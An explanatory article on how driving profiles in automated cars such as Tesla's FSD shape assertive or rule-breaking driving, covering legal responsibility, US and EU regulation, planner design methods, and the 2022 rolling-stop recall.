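# Assertive driving modes and traffic law: who decides how an automated car drives

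## What is a driving profile, and who is legally driving when it is on?

A driving profile is a setting that changes how an automated car drives without changing where it goes. Two cars of the same model, running the same software on the same route, can arrive minutes apart because one owner picked a cautious profile and the other a hurried one. Most of what profiles do is unremarkable, but some let the car break traffic law by rolling through a stop sign or driving above the speed limit. The American carmaker Tesla recalled one such function in 2022 and has since faced further questions from the US safety regulator. In Europe, a committee of national vehicle experts may vote on Tesla's system on 15 December 2026.

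Most of the documented cases involve Tesla. It first sold its system, usually called FSD, as Full Self-Driving (Beta), then as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and in autumn 2026 renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. With FSD on, the car follows a route, turns, changes lanes and stops at lights while the driver watches. In the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of its American owner's manual, Tesla describes a speed profile as a choice of how quickly the car drives and how often it changes lanes to gain speed. American drivers have five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max. In June 2026 a reviewer for The Driven, an Australian electric-car site, had four, without Mad Max.

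European Teslas have none of the five driving profiles. Instead, the driver sets a speed offset, which is how far the car's maximum speed may exceed the speed limit it has detected (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). With an offset of 10%, a car that has detected a limit of 50 km/h may drive at 55 km/h.

A profile can change four things: the car's speed relative to the limit, its distance from other cars, how often it changes lanes, and what it does at stops and junctions. An older set of FSD profiles (Chill, Average and Assertive) covered the last three. InsideEVs, a car news site, listed rolling stops, lane changes, following distance and the handling of yellow lights among the behaviours that Tesla wanted drivers to control. A rolling stop means passing a stop sign slowly without stopping completely.

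Assertiveness is how readily a car takes a gap, keeps its speed or goes first instead of yielding. Tesla uses the word in its release notes, which the third-party service Tessie reproduces in *Version 2026.4.5*: "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." The software's objective underlies every profile. This objective is what the maker builds or trains the software to achieve, including how it weighs time, comfort, risk and rules against each other. A driver who switches from Chill to Hurry shifts that weighing a little, within a range the maker has fixed.

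### Assertive driving, rule-breaking and mistakes

A car can drive assertively without breaking the law. When turning across oncoming traffic, for example, it might wait for an eight-second gap on a cautious profile and a five-second gap on an assertive one. Both turns are legal if nobody has to brake, and the driver waiting behind will prefer the second. Frequent lane changes are also legal if each one is safe. But passing a stop sign at walking pace is illegal, and so is driving at 55 in a 50 zone, even on an empty road.

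The line between assertive and illegal driving is harder to draw for some behaviours than for others. Anyone with a log of the car's speed can check whether it kept to the speed limit or came to a complete stop. Rules on following distance, however, usually require only a gap that is safe in the conditions, and in many places the duty to stop for a yellow light depends on whether the driver can stop safely. A profile that shortens the gap or takes the car through more yellow lights makes the driving more assertive, but whether it breaks a rule is a matter of judgement in each case.

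A car breaks a rule by design when it does what its maker built it to do, and by mistake when the software misreads the road or fails to respond properly. The rolling stop is the model case of a breach by design. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form on which a maker notifies the regulator of a defect, describes a function "designed" to take the car through certain junctions without a complete stop, and only for drivers who had enabled it in their profile settings. In the FSD manual, by contrast, Tesla warns that in rare cases the car may not slow down or stop appropriately for a stop sign or traffic light, a mistake that would look the same as a rolling stop to a pedestrian at the corner.

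An error about the speed limit and a deliberate offset can also occur together. Suppose the sign shows 50 km/h, the software takes the limit to be 70, and the driver has set an offset of 10%. The car may then drive at 77. Of the 27 km/h above the true limit, 20 come from the error and seven from the offset. Better cameras, maps or training could remove the error but not the offset, which lets the car exceed the limit the software has identified, whether or not that limit is correct, so somebody has to decide whether that function should exist.

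A common borderline case is Tesla's Standard profile, which adjusts the car's speed to match the flow of traffic. The manual lists the speed of other vehicles and historical data from other Teslas among the inputs. If the car speeds because the traffic around it is speeding, no engineer has explicitly programmed it to speed. This is still rule-breaking by design, because the maker chose to have the car follow traffic, and how fast traffic moves is well known.

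### Who answers for a traffic offence

Who is legally driving depends on whether a human is supervising. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets out six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed continuously, but a human must supervise and remains "fully responsible" for driving. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must be available to take over on request. At Level 4, the system drives within a limited area and needs no human driver, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere. Here, a driverless car is one whose system does all the driving in its permitted area with nobody supervising from the driver's seat. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers.

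FSD is Level 2. The levels classify systems by how they divide the driving tasks between the person and the software, not by how skilled the software is. As long as the maker requires a person to watch the road and be ready to take over, that person is the driver. This surprises people who have ridden in a car using FSD, because it can complete whole journeys without help. In a five-day test, the reviewer for The Driven completed over half of the journeys without touching a control.

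Tesla tells owners in its manual, "You are driving Model S at all times," and leaves them to decide whether to stop or continue at an intersection. Denmark's road authority, which Vimal cites, also holds drivers fully responsible for keeping to speed limits with FSD on. So an American who chooses Mad Max and is caught speeding should expect to get the ticket.

With ordinary cruise control, the driver sets the speed as a number, which in many cars can be above the limit. With a profile, the driver picks a name and the software turns it into a number. According to Tesla's 2026.4.5 release notes, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now adjusts the profile instead of the precise offset. This is awkward because, under the same notes, the driver is responsible for the car's speed at all times. Tesla argues, as Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its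 Expansion*, that the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. That is reasonable enough for a steady speed on a motorway, because the driver can read the speedometer and brake. The argument is weaker at a stop sign, where the driver has a second or two to notice that the car isn't going to stop, and where Tesla itself warns that the car's behaviour may appear inconsistent.

A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to ticket. For years, driverless cars in California broke traffic rules and got away with it, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on a police news site. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must send the notice to the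 DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged the driving dangerous and asked for priority review. The DMV then investigates. If the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's operating permit, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

The two kinds of company therefore have different reasons to care about traffic offences. A speeding ticket for a Level 2 car goes to the customer. In California, a driverless car's offence goes on the maker's record, and the maker could lose the right to operate after enough offences.

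### How the United States and Europe regulate the car

Traffic law deals with whoever is driving, while vehicle safety law determines whether a maker may sell a car with a given profile. The American and European vehicle safety systems work in opposite order.

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and then put them on sale. Nobody approves driver-assistance software in advance, as TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* points out. If NHTSA later suspects a safety defect, it can open an investigation, demand information from the maker and, if necessary, order a recall. US law requires manufacturers to remedy safety defects through a recall, and the remedy can be an over-the-air software update. Usually the maker makes the formal decision itself, often after talks with the agency. In *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners about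 the rolling stop, Tesla wrote that it "has decided that a defect" exists.

In the United States, federal and state governments also share responsibility for automated cars. NHTSA's guidance to the states says that it regulates the safety design and performance of vehicles, while states regulate human drivers and the operation of vehicles. Speed limits and stop signs are therefore mostly up to the states, but the federal government regulates the software that violates them. So NHTSA cannot demand a recall merely because a setting breaks a state's traffic code. It has to show that the setting makes the car unsafe. States can be stricter about driverless cars, and California requires permits for them. A maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service there, under rules announced in the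 California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Under Europe's type-approval system, a national authority must approve a vehicle system before the maker can sell it, and an EU type approval is valid in all 27 member states, as Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) explains. FSD did not fit the existing rules, so Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, which UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) describes as an exemption for new technologies that do not comply with them. A national authority can grant provisional approval under Article 39 if the technology offers a comparable level of safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Sighs At EU-Wide FSD Approval Delay*. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, granted FSD this approval on 10 April 2026 after 18 months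 of testing.

That approval covers only the Netherlands, but other countries may recognise it, and eleven have. Extending it to the whole EU requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU population, in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The committee meets on 15 December, but its draft agenda lists only a possible vote, as Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026) notes. According to the Danish road authority, if the committee rejects the extension, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, and the national approvals based on it would lapse too.

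Tesla can send a faster driving profile to American cars overnight, and NHTSA must find out what it does after its release. In Europe, an authority tests every update before release and can refuse it, according to TechCentral.ie.

### Why a law-abiding car stands out

Makers would have little reason to offer such settings if human drivers kept to the rules. Many do not. Britain has some of the clearest recent figures, from automatic counters on roads where nothing much slows the traffic. For 2024, the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) give these shares of cars:

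| Road type | Above the limit | More than 10 mph above it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph roads | 43% | 4% |
| Single carriageways with a 60 mph limit | 9% | 1% |
| Motorways (70 mph) | 44% | 7% |

The department chooses sites away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras, and it expects speeding to be less common across the whole network than at these sites. Speeding is also becoming less common. On 30 mph roads, the share was 51% in 2018. Speeding may be more common elsewhere. NRSO, a road-safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, cites European Commission findings that in many EU countries fewer than half of vehicles keep to the limit on city roads. In the United States, an NHTSA survey from 2015, now old, found that most traffic exceeded the limit.

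So a car that never speeds will often be overtaken, and on some roads it will be in the minority. But on British 30 mph roads, more than half of the cars kept to the limit even with a clear road ahead, and the average speed was 30 mph. About nine in ten of the cars that exceeded the limit on those roads did so by 10 mph or less. A maker that wants its car to blend in can cite those drivers to support a small offset above the limit, but hardly a large one.

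Speed counters do not record rolling stops at stop signs, and no comparable official count seems to exist. Most people who drive in a country with four-way stops will have seen plenty of them. A car that halts completely at every stop sign may well surprise the driver behind, who expected it to creep through, but the argument about how often human drivers do so is based so far on everyday experience.

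## How does a setting make the car drive more assertively?

Tesla has not published how its driving profiles work in the software. It tells owners only what each profile does. For example, Sloth keeps under the speed limit and Chill prefers slower lanes. Tesla gave European regulators slightly more detail in *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence for its European application. *Article 39* describes a neural network that imitates human drivers and a path produced by "a continuous probabilistic optimization". That phrase could describe many systems, and it does not show what a profile changes.

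Other engineers have published several ways such a setting can work, and a real car may combine them. These methods differ in whether a more assertive setting can make the car break a rule, which is what matters most for traffic law.

### Weighing time against rules

The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. A common design generates many candidate paths, works out a cost for each and drives the cheapest. In a simple version the cost is:

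J = w_time·T + w_comfort·C + w_risk·R + w_rule·V

T is the time the path takes, C is the discomfort from braking and swerving, R is the estimated risk of a collision, and V is how badly the path breaks a traffic rule. The four w's are weights, and a driving profile can be just a stored list of them.

In an example with invented numbers, a car approaches a stop sign at an empty junction. A full stop takes 3 seconds longer than a rolling stop. The rolling stop breaks a rule, so the planner adds a penalty of 5 (w_rule·V = 5). The two paths are equally comfortable and equally risky.

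| Time weight | Extra cost of the full stop | Extra cost of the rolling stop | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Stops |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Rolls |

The car switches from stopping at stop signs to rolling through them when the time weight passes 5/3, or about 1.67. An engineer who raises the weight because the car feels sluggish at roundabouts could cause rolling stops by accident, without anyone writing an instruction for them. A test at a weight of 1.5 would not reveal the change.

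The other terms also affect the time weight at which the car switches from stopping to rolling. If a pedestrian is waiting at the corner and rolling past adds 2 to the risk, the rolling stop's total is 7, and the car stops even at a time weight of 2. A planner like this rolls only where it estimates that rolling is safe, much as Tesla's recalled function did only under certain conditions. But the estimate covers only what the car has detected, so a pedestrian hidden behind a van adds nothing to R.

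If the rule is instead a hard constraint, the software may not break it, whatever it would gain. The planner first discards every path that passes the sign without stopping, then compares the rest. This rules out the rolling stop, so the car halts whether the time weight is 2, 20 or 2,000. A higher weight still makes the car brake later, spend less time looking and pull away harder, all of which can be legal.

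A planner that treats traffic rules as hard constraints may have no path left if a lorry blocks the lane and a solid line forbids going round it.

Published systems use sums very similar to J, usually with the signs reversed so that the software maximises the sum, called a reward, instead of minimising it. *RIFT* (2025), a method for simulating traffic, adds up six terms: collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed and time. It has one set of weights for a normal driver and another for an aggressive one.

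The shape of V matters as much as its weight. *Pictura* (2026), which trains simulated drivers, penalises speeding only when the car is more than 2 metres per second (about 7 km/h) over the limit. Other terms in the reward favour progress, so the reward encourages speeding within that margin. The effect resembles a small speed offset that doesn't appear in any menu.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that tuning the weights has limits, because the software may still favour whichever term has the larger numbers. It describes an alternative, CaRL, that mainly rewards finishing the route and handles infractions by ending the training run or multiplying the score by a penalty factor. When the penalty multiplies the score, a higher weight on progress also makes the penalty larger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rolling stop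 earns 100 points for progress and a full stop 97, and that breaking the rule multiplies the score by 0.7. The rolling stop then scores 70. Doubling the weight on progress gives 140 against 194, so the full stop still scores higher. The rolling stop would need about 43% more progress than the full stop to beat it, and saving 3 seconds will not achieve that except on a very short journey.

### A ceiling on speed

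A speed offset is simpler than a cost function. It fixes the highest speed the planner may choose:

v_max = detected limit × (1 + offset)

The speed cap v_max is a hard constraint, so the planner will not exceed it, whatever the time weight. But this keeps the car within the speed limit only if v_max is set no higher than that limit. With an offset of 10%, the software will strictly enforce a limit of 55 in a 50 zone.

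A percentage offset enlarges any error in the detected speed limit. If the camera reads a 30 km/h sign as 50 and the driver has set a 10% offset, the car's maximum speed is 55 km/h instead of 33, so an error of 20 km/h becomes one of 22. Measurements from Belgium show that such misreadings happen on real roads. The opposite mistake is less dangerous but very noticeable, because a car that reads a 50 km/h sign as 30 will drive at 33 km/h and hold up the traffic behind it.

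Tesla cites this problem as a reason to make the ceiling follow the surrounding traffic instead. If the software detects a limit of 30 but everyone else is doing 50, the detected limit is probably wrong. In Europe, Tesla's function for adjusting the ceiling to the car's surroundings is called Contextual Max Speed. Tesla asked regulators to let FSD raise its maximum speed to suit the traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

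To support the request, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected samples of driving by its European test fleet. In every sample, the software had raised the speed ceiling above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way. Tesla excluded samples below 25 km/h, which left 680. In 98% of these, the car drove at or below the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it drove slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest surrounding vehicle. Tesla concludes that the function corrects wrongly detected limits "without introducing excessive speeding behaviour".

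The reasoning is circular when traffic is speeding, because Tesla compared its cars' speeds with those of surrounding vehicles rather than with the posted limit. If the limit is 50, the software has read it correctly and traffic is doing 62, a Tesla doing 61 passes the test. It would also pass if the software had misread a 70 sign as 50, but then 61 would be legal. The comparison cannot distinguish between these two cases, and only the second supports Tesla's conclusion.

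Basing a car's maximum speed on surrounding traffic becomes more circular as more cars do it. While most vehicles have human drivers, those drivers set the speed and the automated cars copy it. If every car based its maximum on the cars around it, any speed would count as matching the traffic. If each car could also go slightly faster than the median, say by 2 km/h, the speed of all the traffic could gradually rise.

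An absolute cap would break the circle by letting the software follow traffic only up to, for example, the detected limit plus 10%. But the cap then depends on reading the limit correctly. If the software misreads a 50 sign as 30, it holds the car to 33, which is the problem that following traffic was meant to solve. A maker has to decide which error it prefers, or find a better way to learn the true limit.

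### Following distance and gaps in traffic

Other drivers notice a car's assertiveness mostly from the distance it keeps behind the car ahead and the gaps in traffic it takes. Following distance is easy to program, because a profile only has to change the following time. At 100 km/h, a following time of two seconds leaves 56 metres between the cars, and one second leaves 28.

Gap acceptance works in a similar way. The profile sets the shortest gap the car will take, such as five or eight seconds. A short threshold can cause trouble when the software misjudges how soon the next vehicle will arrive. Suppose an oncoming car is 100 metres away and the software estimates its speed at 50 km/h. The estimated gap is 7.2 seconds, so the automated car turns if its threshold is five seconds and waits if it is eight. If the oncoming car is actually travelling at 80 km/h, it will arrive in 4.5 seconds,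 and only the eight-second threshold will have stopped the automated car from turning into a gap that is too short.

How short can a gap be before assertive becomes dangerous? Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, offered a mathematical answer called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They imagine the worst case that a following driver should reasonably expect: the car in front brakes hard, and the car behind is still accelerating when it happens. The minimum safe distance is then:

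d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b_own or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_lead. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

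Four parameters can therefore make a car more assertive. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with illustrative values, they have these effects:

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Response 1 s, own acceleration 2 m/s², own braking 5 m/s², lead car's braking 8 m/s² | 44.4 m |
| Same, but response time 0.5 s | 29.4 m |
| Same, but own braking 7 m/s² | 30.6 m |
| Same, but lead car's braking at most 6 m/s² | 36.1 m |
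| Same, but own acceleration at most 1 m/s² | 39.6 m |

Some of these changes are easier to justify than others. A computer may react faster than a person, and good brakes may stop the car harder, so a shorter gap can be justified. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same point about automated cars. But the assumption about how hard the lead car will brake is a guess about someone else's vehicle. If that vehicle brakes harder than the profile assumes, the guarantee fails and the cars may collide.

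Excessive caution doesn't work either. If the car had to assume that the one in front could stop instantly, the distance in the example would grow to 69.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally. They also reject the idea that a car may change lanes only where nobody else has to adjust, because that rule would block traffic in most societies. They want regulators to set the parameters.

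*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked the mathematics with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, and showed that cars obeying the rules for driving behind one another will not collide. The proof holds for the assumed braking and response times but does not show which values to choose. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as drawing a line between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving. It calls that line social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

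The formula also contains no speed limit. At 40 m/s (144 km/h), the same assumptions require a gap of 117 metres, and a car that keeps that gap satisfies the rule whatever the road's speed limit. A maker can therefore enforce the safe distance strictly while letting the driver choose to exceed the speed limit.

### Learning from drivers who break the rules

In all these methods, an engineer sets the weights or thresholds by hand. Much current driving software instead uses a neural network that learns from recordings of human drivers. The network receives camera images and a route and produces a path. Training compares that path with the one the human driver took in the same scene and adjusts the network to shrink the difference, without checking whether either path obeys traffic law.

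A network trained on recorded driving also copies the drivers' violations. Suppose seven out of ten recorded drivers pass a certain kind of stop sign at 8 km/h and the other three stop. If the scenes look alike and training penalises the squared error, the best single prediction is the average, 5.6 km/h, and the car would roll through every such sign. Many newer networks avoid this averaging by predicting several possible paths with a probability for each, but rolling through would still be the most likely path.

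Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, presents learning from examples as a strength. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he says the company's AI can pick up subtle value judgments from real-world driving. That is plausible, and useful when a ball rolls into the road. But drivers also make a value judgment about how much a stop sign matters at an empty junction, and the AI could learn from the many who judge badly.

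One remedy is to choose which drivers the network learns from. Tesla says that its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans", and in Europe its trained operators have driven nearly two million miles manually to supply examples. This should help with recklessness, but it is less clear whether it helps with speeding, since a skilled driver who keeps up with fast traffic might well count as high quality.

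Tesla's own tests on fixed routes in six European cities suggest that stop signs are a weak point for its cars. The safety driver intervened in 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 7%, compared with under 1% at intersections. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. The total covers any intervention needed for safety or to prevent a traffic violation, so it doesn't show whether the car rolled through the stop, missed the sign or failed to yield.

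Another remedy is to train the network a second time, using traffic law to score its actions. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) starts with a network already trained on examples, has it generate several candidate actions for the same scene, and scores each one against written traffic rules. An action gets −1 for each rule it breaks, +1 for each rule it satisfies, and 0 for each rule that does not apply. The reward is roughly the average score over the rules that apply, minus a penalty for departing from the human example. Training shifts the network towards the candidates that earned higher rewards than the rest.

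Combining a reward with an imitation penalty corrects pure imitation, but the result again depends on how the engineers weight the two. In a hypothetical case, stopping gets a reward of +1 and a penalty of 0.6 for differing from the human example, for a total of 0.4. Rolling gets a reward of −1 and a penalty of 0.1, for a total of −1.1, so the network learns to stop. If the engineers made the imitation penalty five times as strong, stopping would score −2 and rolling −1.5, and the network would learn to roll.

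### One network, several styles

Training a separate network for each driving style would be wasteful, so researchers usually train a single network and give it the style as an extra input alongside the camera images. In the simplest version, this input is a label.

Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDrive*, labelled nearly 30,000 scenes of real driving in Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. They combined rules about speed, acceleration and distance with the judgment of an AI model that watched the video, and people checked the difficult cases. A scene counted as aggressive if either method said so, but as conservative only if both agreed. The team then trained several networks with the label as an input. To isolate its effect, they took the best one and forced the same style on it in every scene:

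| Style | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the drivable area | Margin before a possible collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 97.38 | 93.20 | 92.01 | 84.01 |
| Normal | 97.66 | 93.32 | 92.16 | 84.21 |
| Conservative | 98.23 | 93.59 | 94.98 | 81.36 |

All the scores are out of 100, and higher is better. The aggressive style fell 2.62 points short of a perfect collision score, about 50% more than the conservative style's 1.77. It made slightly more progress than the conservative style, but no more than the normal style. The other road users in this simulation replay their recorded movements and cannot react, so real drivers might have braked and avoided some of the collisions. The table shows that the aggressive style was somewhat less safe, but it doesn't cover red lights or speed limits, so it can't show whether the style was also less lawful.

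The benchmark also adjusts its comfort standard to the driving style. Its limits on acceleration and jolting are 20% higher for an aggressive driver and 20% lower for a conservative one. This makes sense because comfort is a matter of taste. The collision standard is the same for all styles.

Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) objected in *PersonaDrive* that labels of this kind are guesses about what a driver intended. They asked 15 people to drive routes in a simulator three times each, once conservatively, once neutrally and once aggressively. The system stores these drives in a separate database for each style. At every step, it finds the two moments in the chosen database that are most similar to the current one and gives them to the network as examples. Switching from the conservative database to the aggressive one raised the average speed by 19.8%. The team reports fewer accidents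 and traffic violations than earlier systems had, but this comparison doesn't show whether the aggressive setting broke more rules than the conservative one.

Adjustable weights can give the driver a slider instead of a few fixed, labeled choices. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained one network to respond to user-set weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. They used reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulator and learns from the rewards it receives. The aggressiveness objective rewarded hard acceleration and sharp turning. In 480 test drives, acceleration rose clearly with the aggressiveness weight.

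Users cannot change the penalties for collisions, leaving the lane and breaking the speed limit, which belong to a core reward that the four weights do not affect. Even the speed preference rewards the car for matching a target based on the limit, not for going as fast as possible. This is a sensible way to build a profile, although a strong enough style reward could in principle outweigh the core penalties.

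The experiment doesn't show whether that happened. Surmann and colleagues averaged their collision and lane figures over all the preference settings, so a reader cannot compare the aggressive drives with the gentle ones. They also left out traffic lights. The cars completed only 57% of their routes on average, so this was a demonstration, far from a finished product.

Other projects make the weight given to the rules themselves adjustable, using a technique called reward conditioning. As *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes it, the software draws random weights for the terms of the reward at the start of each training run and gives them to the network as an input. The network learns to drive under many different objectives, and fixing the weights later selects one style. In *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), a single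 number sets all the style weights together, and the conservative, moderate and aggressive modes are three points on a continuous scale.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a setting that can affect whether a car obeys traffic law. During training, the researchers varied the penalty weight for running a red light between 0 and 1. At 0 there was no penalty, so the network also learned to drive without regard for red lights. For actual use, the researchers fixed the weight at 1.0 as part of a "careful-driver" setting. The same network can drive carefully or carelessly depending on its inputs, so whoever controls the inputs decides how the car drives.

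Researchers can also let people's preferences set the weights, but the result can be dangerous. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a program learned the reward for an overtaking task from preferences for aggressive or timid driving. The default reward weighted overtaking and collisions at 0.5 each. From the aggressive preferences, the program learned a weight of 2.7 for overtaking and almost nothing for collisions. From the timid ones, it learned a collision penalty of 2.4. The method did not protect the collision penalty, so a preference for bold overtaking was enough to nearly eliminate it, without anyone asking for crashes.

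### Ranking the rules above the style

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to protect such rules without making them unbreakable, developed for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, which belonged to the car supplier Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a path violates it, with 0 for full compliance.

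In the simplest case, the rules form a ranked list, and the planner compares two paths on the top rule first. It moves to the next rule only if they tie. More generally, path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Some rules may have no fixed order between them, which leaves the maker free to choose one.

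If the car in the stop sign example ranks avoiding collisions first, stopping at the sign second and saving time last, it will make a full stop even at the empty junction. Both paths are equal on collisions, and only the full stop obeys the sign. The car chooses without considering the 3 seconds, so there is no weight for a profile to increase.

Except in an emergency, the result is the same as with a hard constraint. Suppose an obstacle appears and the car can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. A planner that treats the line as a hard constraint will either hit the obstacle or fail to find a path. With a rulebook, the car crosses the line because avoiding a collision ranks higher.

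Since the car may sometimes have to break a rule, the function should measure the size of the violation. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If the function returns 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, it penalizes a car that has to exceed the limit briefly no more for driving at 90 km/h than at 46. They suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. With the second measure, ten seconds at 46 km/h would score 10, and ten seconds at 60 km/h would score 150.

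In Censi and colleagues' example ordering of rules for a robotaxi, human safety is at the top, and comfort and progress are at the bottom. A driving profile could safely change the bottom of the list. One owner might put progress above comfort and get brisk acceleration, and another might do the reverse, but both cars would stop at stop signs. Censi and colleagues also suggest learning some of the lower settings from local drivers, such as how much room to leave when passing an obstacle, because the safety rules above would still hold.

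The usual worry about strict ranking is that the car gets stuck, because a higher rule always overrides a lower one, however badly the lower one is broken. If a van is unloading on a narrow street with a solid centre line, and keeping to the lane ranks above making progress, the car will wait until the van leaves. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go round.

The planner built by Censi and colleagues always produces a plan, because it rules out no outcome and picks the least bad one. They also add a rule against being blocked and rank it above lane keeping, which makes waiting behind an obstacle the worst option. The lower-ranked rules then determine what the car does instead. In plans for a Renault Zoe test car, ranking clearance above lane keeping took the car over the line with plenty of room. Reversing the order kept it in its lane, closer to the parked vehicle.

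This solves the case of the van, but somebody has to define "blocked". A parked van surely counts, a tractor doing 20 km/h might, and a car ahead that keeps to the speed limit should not. The wider the definition, the more this becomes a rule against delay. Since the rule ranks above the traffic laws, saving time would then take priority over laws it was supposed to rank below.

A maker could also write the tolerance into a rule. If the speed rule starts counting only at 10% above the limit, the car will still drive at 55 in a 50 zone, however high the rule ranks. Ranking prevents a profile from overriding a rule, but it can't make the rule match the law. Someone has to draft each rule. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

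## What did Tesla's rolling-stop setting do, and why was it recalled?

From October 2020, Tesla's FSD software included a function designed to let a car pass a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. Tesla began switching the function off in February 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. In recall report 22V-037, filed on 27 January 2022, Tesla counted 53,822 affected vehicles and put the share with the defect at 100%, since all of them ran software with the function.

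### The seven conditions

The function worked only at all-way stops. These are junctions, common in North America, where every approach has a stop sign and drivers take turns. Tesla listed seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

1. The owner had enabled the function in the FSD profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
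5. The software detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. The car had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The car could roll through the intersection at 0.1 to 5.6 mph only if all seven conditions held; otherwise it came to a complete stop. On this description, the full stop was a hard constraint with a written exception, and the software did not weigh the seconds saved against a penalty for not stopping.

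The owner controlled only the first condition. Stumpf (2022) pointed out in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* that most of the others depended on the software interpreting the scene correctly. The software had to recognise an all-way stop, know the speed limits on all the roads and detect everyone nearby. The fourth condition covers only moving cars. Read literally, it would let the car roll while another driver waited at the opposite sign, though Tesla may have handled that case elsewhere in the software.

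### Two Octobers

Press reports disagree about when the rolling stops began. Tesla's recall report gives the date as 20 October 2020, when the company sent release 2020.40.4.10 to a small group of early testers. Stumpf cited that report but dated the rolling stops to October 2021. Lambert, in *Tesla is hit by 'safety recall' of all Full Self-Driving Beta cars*, gives the correct year and adds that the function "went mostly unnoticed".

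The named profiles arrived in October 2021 with FSD Beta 10.3. Tesla North's *Tesla 2021.36.5.2 Software Update* (2021) carried the release notes on 23 October. Tesla soon withdrew 10.3 because of a fault with left turns at traffic lights, then a day later issued 10.3.1, which kept the profiles, according to the Verge article in the AI Incident Database's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' beta has an 'assertive' driving mode* (2022).

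Nedelea (2022), in *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, copied out the descriptions that owners saw on the screen. They come to this:

| Profile | Following distance | Lane changes to gain speed | Rolling stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chill | Larger | Fewer | Not mentioned |
| Average | Medium | Not mentioned | "may perform rolling stops" |
| Assertive | Smaller | More frequent; stays in passing lanes | "may perform rolling stops" |

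Assertive and the middle setting both allowed rolling stops, and only Chill did not. An owner who chose the middle setting to avoid either extreme therefore still got a car that could roll through stop signs. Some reports, including the Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2022), connected rolling stops only with Assertive.

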